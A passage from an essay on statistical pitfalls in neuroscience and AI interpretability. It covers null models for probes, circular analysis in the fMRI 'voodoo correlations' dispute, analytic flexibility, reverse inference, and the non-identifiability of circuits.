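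How well probes score on an untrained network depends on the task. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes networks that have to follow a chain of links from node to node for several steps. No single word in the prompt shows where the chain leads, so the network has to compute it. Probes on an untrained version scored within 0.008 of chance at every point tested.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs that a language model has memorised particular texts. Its measure averaged 0.323 across the layers of a trained Pythia-70M and 0.188 across those of one with random weights, so nearly three fifths of the average effect appeared without training. But the effect changed with depth very differently in the two networks. In the random network it peaked at 0.327 in the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, while in the trained network it reached 0.643 in the fourth and was still 0.241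 in the sixth. The average alone would have been misleading, so the paper seems right to base its claims on the deeper layers.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used random versions of three language models to check a method that looks for meaningful features in a few raw dimensions of the activations. The method found none of 175 features in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 in the random Mistral. The paper attributes the leftover signal to similarities between embeddings that survive random layers, and suggests the effect is stronger in Mistral because its vocabulary is smaller. Each model had only one random version, so the formula above could not give any single feature a p-value below 1/2.

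Tools other than probes also find something in random networks. Méloux and colleagues list similar reports for sparse autoencoders and for causal abstraction, a way of matching a network's parts to a proposed algorithm.

### Which null answers which question

Randomizing every weight is only one way to create a null model. Other methods preserve more of the trained network, and a result that passes a test against one null model may fail against another.

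| Null | What it keeps | What a result that beats it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize all weights | Architecture and inputs | Training added something |
| Randomize the layers, keep the embeddings | Learned word vectors | Training the layers added something |
| Randomize one block | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned matters |
| Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons or directions |
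| Shuffle the labels | The trained network and its activations | The tool isn't just fitting whatever labels it gets |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added something |
| Pick random components | The trained network and the circuit's size | The chosen components matter more than arbitrary ones |

People easily confuse controls that shuffle the labels with controls that randomize the network's weights. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe was right about 88% of the time with the real labels and 28% with random ones, no better than chance. This rules out a probe so flexible that it learns the task by itself. It doesn't show whether the information came from the model's training, because a probe that reads parts of speech from random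 embeddings would pass the same check.

Rotation is a poor null for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn correspondingly rotated weights and reach the same accuracy. It suits claims about individual neurons, because each "neuron" after rotation is a mixture of many original ones. Checkpoints help show when in training a finding appears. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that some structures in language models form abruptly during training, and that models tend to learn syntax before meaning. A result may therefore be much stronger than the same analysis gives on one checkpoint, but no stronger than it gives on a slightly later one.

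Researchers who intervene on a network need nulls for the intervention as well, because adding a vector to the activations may change the output even if the vector has no special meaning. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes two controls. The first is to draw a random direction with the same statistical spread as the real activations, to test whether any typical direction would have the same effect. The second is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole fitting procedure, to test whether the procedure produces the effect by itself.

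The last null in the table is for circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This is a weak test, because almost any sensible search should find something better than connections picked at random. It also doesn't show whether the same search would find good circuits in an untrained network.

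A null can also expose a fault in a measure that seemed sound. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) examined eight measures of how similar two sets of activations are. One control paired each input's activations in one set with a different input's activations in the other, which should have removed any similarity. Three measures fell to zero, but the other five still showed some similarity. The paper gives single values without confidence intervals, so small differences between the measures may not mean much.

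The choice of null can decide the outcome of a whole project. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data, and at least 15 large effects disappeared under strict nulls. One of the largest effects was positive in all six splits of the data but survived the strict nulls in only one. The strictest check requires a result to beat the 95th percentile of every kind of null. Like strict thresholds in fMRI, this check will remove some real effects along with the false ones.

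Before running any of these tests, a researcher has to know what a score of zero would mean. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes the null a method targets from the null its score identifies. If a shuffled-label test gives a score of zero, the probe couldn't read the labels from those activations. Finding out whether the network had learned the labels would require a different test.

### Checking the scores for neuron labels

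Some errors arise outside the network. Researchers often describe a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature with a short label such as "pets", then calculate a score for how well the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, sanity-checked these scores by corrupting the label while leaving the neuron unchanged.

Their example is a neuron that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates on the two dogs and the cat. They define recall as the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label, and precision as the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

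| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on these failures. The missing labels test takes the list of inputs that fit the correct label and removes half at random. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long. Either change should lower the score. A scoring method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. They ran the tests on neurons from image and language networks and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

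Of 18 scoring methods, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Precision detected the missing labels for only 46% of the real neurons, and recall didn't detect the extra labels for any of them. The recall result is worrying because people usually check a label by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most and asking whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring recall, so a label that is far too broad can get a perfect score.

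Most of the failures come from neurons that rarely activate. Suppose a neuron activates on 5 of 10,000 inputs, and a label fits those 5 and 5 others. Compared with a label that fits only the first 5, plain accuracy falls from 100% to 99.95%, too little to count as a change, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoder features are meant to activate rarely, so the choice of score matters a lot for them.

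The results also depend on how researchers choose the inputs. Correlation passed both tests when researchers drew inputs evenly from the whole dataset, but failed when half of the inputs were the ones that activated the neuron most. Automated labelling often uses this shortcut because it needs fewer examples. With the shortcut, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as output-layer neurons that stand for a class. A good score should rank the correct label above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 and recall 0.67. Precision failed the missing labels test but reached 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 for F1 and IoU, so failing a check doesn't always make a score much worse in practice. Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a score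 is good, either. Cosine similarity passed both and came second here with 0.87, but the researchers were wary of relying on it because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

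## Selecting and testing on the same data

Comparing a result with noise or with an untrained network helps show whether there is an effect, but not how strong it is. A common shortcut, called circular analysis or double dipping, makes effects look stronger than they are. Researchers search thousands of voxels for the ones that show an effect best, then use the same data to measure the effect in those voxels. Some of the chosen voxels stand out partly by luck, and because the data are the same, that luck also raises the measurement.

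*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* gives an example from recordings of neurons. A treatment has no overall effect on firing rates, but when the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. This pattern can appear even if the treatment does nothing, because a neuron whose first reading happened to be unusually low tends to have a higher second one.

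### How selection inflates a correlation

Suppose researchers scan 20 people, give them an anxiety questionnaire, and calculate at every voxel the correlation r between brain activity and anxiety. The statistical test converts r into a score:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 20 people, a correlation must be at least 0.68 in either direction (t of at least 3.92) to reach p < 0.001. If the test looks only for positive correlations, the threshold is 0.65. Every voxel that passes the two-sided test therefore has a sample correlation of at least 0.68 in either direction, whether the true value is 0, 0.2 or 0.5.

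In pure noise, the voxels that pass the threshold with a positive correlation have an average correlation of about 0.71. Among 50,000 independent voxels, about 25 will pass this way. Researchers often then average the activity of the selected voxels and correlate that average with anxiety, which inflates the correlation further. Averaging cancels the noise that differs between voxels and keeps the part that happens to match the questionnaire. For 25 independent noise voxels, the resulting correlation would be about 0.98. Voxels in a real scan share much of their noise, so the increase is smaller.

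### The survey behind "voodoo correlations"

The best-known attack on this practice is Vul, Harris and colleagues, in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, published in 2009. They started from correlations that seemed too high to be possible. Neither a questionnaire nor a scan gives exactly the same result twice, and this limits how well the two can agree:

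expected observed r = true r × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of scan)

A measure's reliability is how closely its results agree when it is repeated. Vul and colleagues estimated reliability at no more than about 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for scans, so they expected even a perfect relationship between the two to give a correlation of only about 0.74. Yet one study of 13 people had found a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Another had reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

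The published descriptions of methods were too brief to show how these numbers had been calculated, so Vul and colleagues emailed the researchers behind 55 articles to ask. They got answers for 53. In 28 of these, researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the behaviour and had then reported the correlation from the same data. Those analyses also produced most of the suspicious values, including 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in a later count.

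Applying the method to only one group can also create an apparent difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the voxel because it had the strongest correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. The pattern was reversed in another region, which they had chosen for its correlation in women.

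The paper circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" before the journal published it under a milder title. In *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Neuroskeptic counted the change as a victory for the critics.

### What the accused researchers replied

Matthew Lieberman, a co-author of the social rejection study, replied with Elliot Berkman and Tor Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that the studies had run one valid test, searching the whole brain for voxels with a reliable correlation, and that the correlations and plots only described what the search found. In an interview with Lehrer, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, Lieberman compared this to looking for colleges where psychology grades are higher than sociology grades. Someone who finds such colleges can describe them without claiming that the same is true of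 all colleges.

A related reply was that the researchers had already corrected for multiple comparisons when they selected the voxels. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) added that with a valid correction, nearly all surviving voxels contain a real effect, so a simulation of pure noise is irrelevant.

This is a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists, but not of the correlation's reported size. A stricter threshold makes the inflation worse, because a voxel needs a higher correlation to pass. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2009) sided with Vul. He doubted that true effects in the brain are ever exactly zero, so he thought a guarantee against false alarms was of little use.

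The corrections weren't always valid either. The social rejection study used a threshold of p < 0.005 with at least ten neighbouring voxels, and reported a false positive rate below one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated noise with those settings, they found a false cluster in 60% to nearly 100% of runs, depending on how much of the scanned volume they assumed to be brain. They traced the error to a table for single two-dimensional slices, which researchers had applied to whole brains. Vul, Harris and colleagues stressed in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"* (2009) that most of the surveyed studies did not contain this error.

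The claim that the correlations were only descriptive is hard to reconcile with what some of the researchers had written. The reply quotes a 2005 paper that Lieberman co-wrote, which claimed that a brain region explained 74% of the variation in a bodily sense, while a questionnaire explained only 16%. That comparison makes sense only if 74% is an estimate of the effect's size.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager estimated the inflation at about 0.12, which they called modest, by comparing the average circular and non-circular correlations in Vul's sample. But the published non-circular results were also mostly significant, so their average was probably too high as well. Reanalysing the original data gives a better estimate, but in 2009 Vul and colleagues knew of only one case, which is too few to establish the typical inflation. In that case, Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford recalculated a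 correlation of about 0.81 using separate data for selection and measurement. It fell to about 0.56, and the share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%.

The critics were right that the "impossible" limit of 0.74 applies to the average over many samples, so a single sample can exceed it. Lieberman also pointed out that some questionnaires are more reliable than Vul and colleagues had assumed. Nichols and Poline wrote that with 25 people, an observed correlation of 0.9 is entirely consistent with a true correlation of 0.7. But their rough formula for the margin of error doesn't work well near 1. Fisher's transformation, a standard and more accurate method, gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 0.86 for samples from a true correlation of 0.7. A value of 0.9 would therefore be rare in a region chosen beforehand, but easy to find by searching thousands of voxels for the highest correlation.

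Five researchers from different sides of the dispute, including Vul and Nichols, later answered the same 14 questions and wrote down what they could agree on in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, and that slight distortions are common and severe errors less common. They still disagreed about whether papers should ever print such estimates, even with a warning.

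### Separate data and its price

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a region without looking at the effect they want to measure, for example by using an anatomical atlas or data from a different task. But the effect may lie outside that region or fill only a small part of it. Alternatively, they can choose voxels with one half of the data and measure the effect with the other half.

How to split the data depends on the claim. Vul and colleagues suggested splitting each person's scanning runs, which keeps the number of people the same but makes each person's measurement noisier by a factor of √2. Nichols objected that the two halves still come from the same people. If the sample happens to contain several anxious people with an active insula, both halves will show that pattern. A claim about where an effect occurs in people generally therefore needs to be tested on new people, but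 Nichols thought that "life is too short and research budgets too limited" to demand a second experiment every time. Researchers can avoid a second experiment by leaving out one person at a time, selecting voxels using everyone else, and testing the result on the person left out.

### Small samples

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mostly blamed low statistical power, meaning the studies had little chance of detecting an effect that exists. In his example, researchers choose ten brain regions by anatomy, which avoids circular selection of voxels. The true correlation in each region is 0.4, and they test 20 people with a threshold of p < 0.005. The power is 13%, so on average only 1.3 of the ten regions pass. A region needs an observed correlation of at least 0.6 to pass, and those that do average 0.69, so anyone who reads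 only about the significant regions will overestimate the true correlation.

Low power also makes a widespread effect look local. If half the brain correlates with a trait at 0.3, a small study will find a few spots with correlations of 0.75 or more and miss the rest. Yarkoni cites a study of 14 people that found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 with a personality trait, and a follow-up with 53 people that found −0.28.

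Vul and colleagues accepted much of this. The studies in their survey with correlations around 0.8 had 12 people on average and at most 16. Vul and colleagues compared circular analysis to the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish significant results and leave the others unpublished. A search through the brain leaves out a very large number of results in the same way, but within a single study.

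It seems to me more accurate to treat these as one problem than as rival explanations.

Both come from a threshold that only high correlations can pass, and a larger sample lowers it. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.32 is enough for p < 0.001, so chance can't inflate a voxel's correlation nearly as much. Separate data would correct the reported size in a study of 20 people, but the study would still miss most real effects. Yarkoni calculated that detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes 29 people for one region at p < 0.05, and 60 for a search at p < 0.001.

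Few studies had that much power. Button and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the median power of neuroscience studies was about 21%. Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, add that even a true effect that only just reaches p = 0.05 has about a 50% chance of reaching it again in an identical study. Experiments that compare tasks within each person need fewer participants than studies of correlations across people. But Yates (2018), in *Psychologist calls for more study subjects in MRI experiments*, reports an analysis in which task studies with about 30 participants were only modestly replicable.

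In 2022, Marek and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people to measure the usual size of correlations between brain measures and traits. The median was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. They concluded that such studies need thousands of people. Tamas Spisak and colleagues replied in 2023 that this holds for studies that test one brain measure at a time. They argued that models combining many measures can give replicable results with hundreds of people, or sometimes fewer, if researchers test the predictions on people whose data weren't used to fit the model. The 2022 conclusion still applies to the older studies, because they mostly correlated single regions with traits in a couple of dozen people.

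### Circular analysis outside personality research

The problem extended beyond social neuroscience. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They didn't conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion may be small.

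Selecting and testing on the same data can also produce a finding where there is no effect at all. In one demonstration, researchers tried to work out from brain activity which kind of object a person was looking at and which of two judgements the person was making about it. They picked the voxels using all of the runs, then trained the analysis on odd-numbered runs and tested it on even-numbered ones. The test runs had therefore influenced the selection, even though training and testing used separate runs. Accuracy was above 90% for both the object and the judgement, where guessing would give 50%, and it was just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans it fell to about 75% for the object and to chance for the judgement, so the result for the judgement had been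 an artefact.

A second demonstration simulated a region that really was active, responding equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. The researchers located the region by comparing A with D, using a proper correction, and then tested A against B. A valid test would give a false positive in about 5 of 100 simulations, but this one gave 20, because voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be included if noise had raised their response to A.

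Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular analysis has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade. He uses the term differently, for studies that rediscover what neuroscientists already know, so his figure can't be added to the earlier counts. As a deliberately silly example, he defines "cosmicity" as a network's resemblance to the universe. Brains have much more of it than a random network does, because brains and the universe both consist of billions of elements arranged in space. A test against a random network will therefore almost always succeed, but cosmicity adds nothing to what is known about how neurons connect.

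Such a finding may replicate perfectly, so testing it on new data won't reveal the problem. Rubinov proposes generating artificial networks that share all the known features but are otherwise random, and checking whether the new feature is still unusual compared with them. Researchers must first decide which features count as known and build a model to generate the networks, and Rubinov acknowledges that even vision research has no agreed benchmark of this kind.

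### Many defensible analyses

Even when researchers select and test on separate data, their results can depend on how they analyze it. They have to choose how much to blur the images, how to correct for head movement, which software to use and where to draw the boundary of a region. Each choice may be reasonable and involve no double dipping, but different choices can give different answers. This is called analytic flexibility. It becomes a form of selection if researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked. It matters even if they try only one, because readers can't tell what the others would have shown.

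Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, listed two to four common options for each of ten steps in analyzing one fMRI experiment. Combining the options gave 6,912 analyses, and applying five corrections for multiple comparisons to each gave 34,560 maps. Some results were fairly consistent across the analyses, while others varied a good deal.

To study which analyses researchers choose, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and reported the results in 2020. The scans came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. Half of the people saw a range of gains twice as large as the range of losses, and the other half saw equal ranges. The teams tested nine hypotheses about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, which respond to value, and the amygdala, which researchers often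 link to fear. No two teams used the same analysis.

| Hypothesis | Teams that found it, larger gains | Teams that found it, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Gains raise activity in the prefrontal area | 37% | 21% |
| Gains raise activity in the striatum | 23% | 33% |
| Losses lower activity in the prefrontal area | 84% | 33% |
| Losses raise activity in the amygdala | 6% | 6% |

The ninth hypothesis, that the amygdala responds more to losses in the group with equal ranges, also had support from 6% of teams. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. The three amygdala hypotheses, which almost every team rejected, lower this average. On the first hypothesis in the table, two teams picked at random would disagree 47% of the time.

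The teams' maps were more alike than their conclusions. Before thresholding, many of the maps were strongly correlated, and a combined analysis found significant agreement about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers. Publishing the full map, as Nichols suggested, helps with this problem and takes little effort. Researchers can also fix the analysis in advance, which stops them from choosing an analysis for its result but doesn't show whether another reasonable choice would have changed that result. Finding out requires running many analyses and reporting them all, which takes computing time and some judgement about which analyses to include.

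### Labels and circuits

Interpretability researchers double dip when they name a neuron from the inputs that activate it most and then judge the name on those same inputs. Suppose someone reads the ten sentences that most activate a neuron and considers 1,000 possible themes, each present in a tenth of all sentences. Even if the neuron has nothing to do with any of them, an average of 1.6 themes will appear in at least five of the ten sentences. Such a theme should appear in only about one of ten new sentences that strongly activate the neuron. Checking the label on new sentences is therefore an easy remedy, which mainly takes time to read or score them.

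Testing a neuron's label on new sentences from the same source isn't always enough. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, using several collections of text. People could often see a clear theme in the top sentences from one collection, but those from another suggested a different theme for the same neuron. Each collection covers only part of what the network can represent, and sentences with similar activations tend to have similar meanings, so the top sentences for almost any neuron look coherent. The themes were real patterns within a collection, and a fresh sample from it would have confirmed them. Testing a label on different kinds of text, and on inputs that activate the neuron only weakly, can reveal the problem, but it often leaves researchers with a longer and less satisfying label, or none.

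A circuit search has the same weakness as picking voxels. If a search scores 10,000 connections by their average effect over a set of prompts and keeps the best 100, those 100 will average about 2.7 standard errors above zero on these prompts even if no connection matters. On new prompts, they would average zero. Faithfulness measured on the prompts used in the search is therefore likely to be too high. The size of the error depends on the number of prompts and how much their results varied.

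Researchers can usually generate more prompts easily. But if they only change the names in a template such as "Mary and John went to the shop", the test is weaker than one that also varies the wording. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists failure to generalise as a common problem with published circuits.

Circuit analysis also lets researchers choose among several methods. In activation patching, they run a network on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda showed in 2024 that the result can depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and how they measure the change. To corrupt the prompt, researchers may replace one name with another or add random noise to the word vectors, which can push the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. To measure the change, they may use the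 probability of the right answer or the gap between its score and a wrong answer's. If corruption has already brought the probability close to zero, a component that works against the right answer can hardly lower it further, so researchers may miss that component unless they measure the gap. Two kinds of corruption, two measures, three prompt templates and three cut-offs for the circuit's size already make 36 possible analyses.

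In 2025, Méloux and colleagues measured this instability in EAP-IG, an automatic method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They resampled the inputs, paraphrased the prompts, changed the method's settings and added noise to the interventions. The resulting circuits differed considerably in structure, and the method was sensitive to its settings.

A researcher can repeat the search on 100 resampled sets of prompts and report how often each connection appears, which takes roughly 100 times as much computation. A connection that appears in 95 of the searches deserves more confidence than one that appears in 20. Resampling won't detect a fault in how the researcher corrupted the prompts, because all 100 searches would share it, so the researcher also needs to vary the settings.

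## When a sound measurement does not support the claim

More data, stricter thresholds and separate test sets would fix most of the errors described so far, but not non-identifiability or a mismatch between measurement and claim.

### Reverse inference

A scan can show that a brain region was active during a task. Researchers often want to know which mental process the person was using, so they work backwards from the region to the process. This is reverse inference. In 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, broke it into three steps:

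1. In this study, region Z was active during a task.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were supposedly using mental process X.
3. Therefore, people use process X during this task.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because Z may also be active during other processes. The conclusion would follow only if Z were active during X alone.

In one of Poldrack's examples, people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. The dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, was active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum of rats was more active during suckling than after cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack wrote that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, explained unexpected activity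 this way. Two years earlier, he and Anthony Wagner had presented reverse inference to psychologists as a way to learn about the mind, in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*

How much support does the activity give? Bayes' rule provides the answer:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the probability, before the scan, that the task involves process X. P(Z | X) is how often region Z is active when people use X, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active when they don't.

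Poldrack applied the rule to the claim that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means someone is using language. He searched for activity inside a 20 mm cube in that area, using BrainMap, a database with 3,222 comparisons between conditions from 749 papers.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). If language was as likely as not before the scan, then:

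P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The ratio of the two rates, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, which measures how much the activity should shift the odds. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task wasn't designed to involve, so the starting probability is often below 0.5. If the starting probability is 0.2, activity in Broca's area raises it only to 0.36.

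A smaller region is more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube, but what researchers commonly call Broca's area is about the size of a 28 mm cube. Scanning more people would measure its activity more precisely but would not make the region more selective.

### When the inference can work

Other evidence can raise the starting probability. Researchers who inferred emotion from brain activity during moral dilemmas also timed the answers. In dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to approve of the act than to reject it. In impersonal dilemmas, they took longer to reject it. Poldrack thought such results strengthened the inference, provided the explanation of the timing was plausible.

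Larger databases give better estimates of selectivity. In 2011, Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues introduced Neurosynth, which automatically collects coordinates and key terms from thousands of papers. It estimates how well activity at each voxel predicts that a study is about a given topic, such as pain.

Decoding uses the pattern of activity across many voxels, which can be selective even if no single region is. In 2009, Poldrack and colleagues trained classifiers on scans of people doing eight different tasks. The classifiers identified the task 80% of the time for people whose scans weren't in the training data, compared with 13% for guessing. This accuracy directly measures how well the inference works, at least for those eight tasks.

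Choosing between two specific explanations is also easier than identifying a process from all the possibilities. Suppose a region is active in 60% of memory tasks, 5% of arithmetic tasks and 40% of all others. Its activity is weak evidence for memory when the person could have been doing any task, but if the task must have been either memory or arithmetic, the Bayes factor for memory is 12. Henson (2006) proposed a related approach called forward inference, in which researchers use qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between competing theories of a mental process.

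These methods are limited by their categories. BrainMap classified studies under broad headings such as attention, memory and language, but many claims are much narrower. A classifier can only choose among the tasks in its training data. Even with a large database, people can disagree about what counts as selective. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain, and Yarkoni replied that the region is active in many other kinds of study.

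So a reverse inference can be sound if someone has measured its accuracy against the relevant alternatives. Researchers have no such support when they informally explain unexpected activation by citing a few earlier papers. Poldrack (2008) recommended using such informal inferences mainly to suggest further experiments.

### Readable but unused

High probe accuracy, as noted earlier, doesn't show that a network uses a property. A toy network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built for another purpose illustrates why. Its input is a number x, its three hidden units hold the values (x, 0, x), and its output is:

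y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can read x perfectly from either h₁ or h₃, but the network uses only h₃, because it multiplies h₁ by zero. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show which unit the network uses. Comparing the network with randomized ones doesn't show this either, because that comparison only tests whether training put the information there.

Language networks also hold information they don't need. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that probes could recover grammatical properties that the task didn't require. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks had started with. In artificial tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied at random and was useless for the task.

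*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists amnesic probing among the proposed remedies. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. They removed the information a linear probe would use to read a property, then checked whether the network's predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network relied on the property. Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it, so researchers need controls before they attribute a change in the predictions to that property.

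A high score may not show that a particular property is readable. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted lists of properties for 541 concepts from BERT's word vectors. The score was 0.25, close to the 0.27 that the method reached when it predicted the lists from themselves. They then replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might be listed as a vehicle, and the score fell only to 0.23. A small drop isn't surprising, since all the other properties stayed correct, but it means the overall score is no evidence that the vectors encode categories. When they shuffled all the properties, the score was 0.10. That is less than half the original score, so the real properties did make a difference, although the researchers describe the two scores as nearly the same.

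### Lesions in a microprocessor

Disabling components, as researchers do in circuit analysis, tests more directly what a system uses. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study the effects of brain damage. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this and other standard methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers already understood completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

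They disabled one transistor at a time by leaving it permanently on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Someone could conclude from these results that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording's experiment correctly identified which transistors each of three games needed, but this didn't reveal what the transistors do. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor may matter for only one of the games because of the particular operations that game performs while starting up, and Jonas and Kording thought the pattern unlikely to hold for other games.

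Recording the transistors without disabling them was misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. The researchers suspected that the transistors' activity and the brightness both changed with the stage of the game.

They also warned against generalizing from a chip to a brain, which is noisier, slower and far more parallel, and can reassign work after damage. They thought the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this, because they can choose a network's inputs freely.

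### Two pathways, three perfect circuits

Disabling components can also fail because a network has more than one way to produce an output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal case. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Either component, A or B, can produce the correct output by itself, which is called overdetermination. If a researcher disables one by setting it to 0, the other still does, so testing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters.

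The table first shows the usual faithfulness test for both inputs, with everything outside the circuit set to 0. It then shows two interventions on single components.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, set A to 1 | X = 0, set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
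| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits pass the usual test perfectly: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. A preference for the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components, which is the only complete description, and leaves A and B tied. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Intervening on single components does identify the correct circuit. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B ignores the change to A and outputs 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both.

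Activation patching can distinguish these circuits, because copying A's value from a run in which X is 1 has the same effect as setting A to 1 when X is 0. That is easy in this example because we can see both pathways. But in a large network, a backup pathway may become active only for certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose it.

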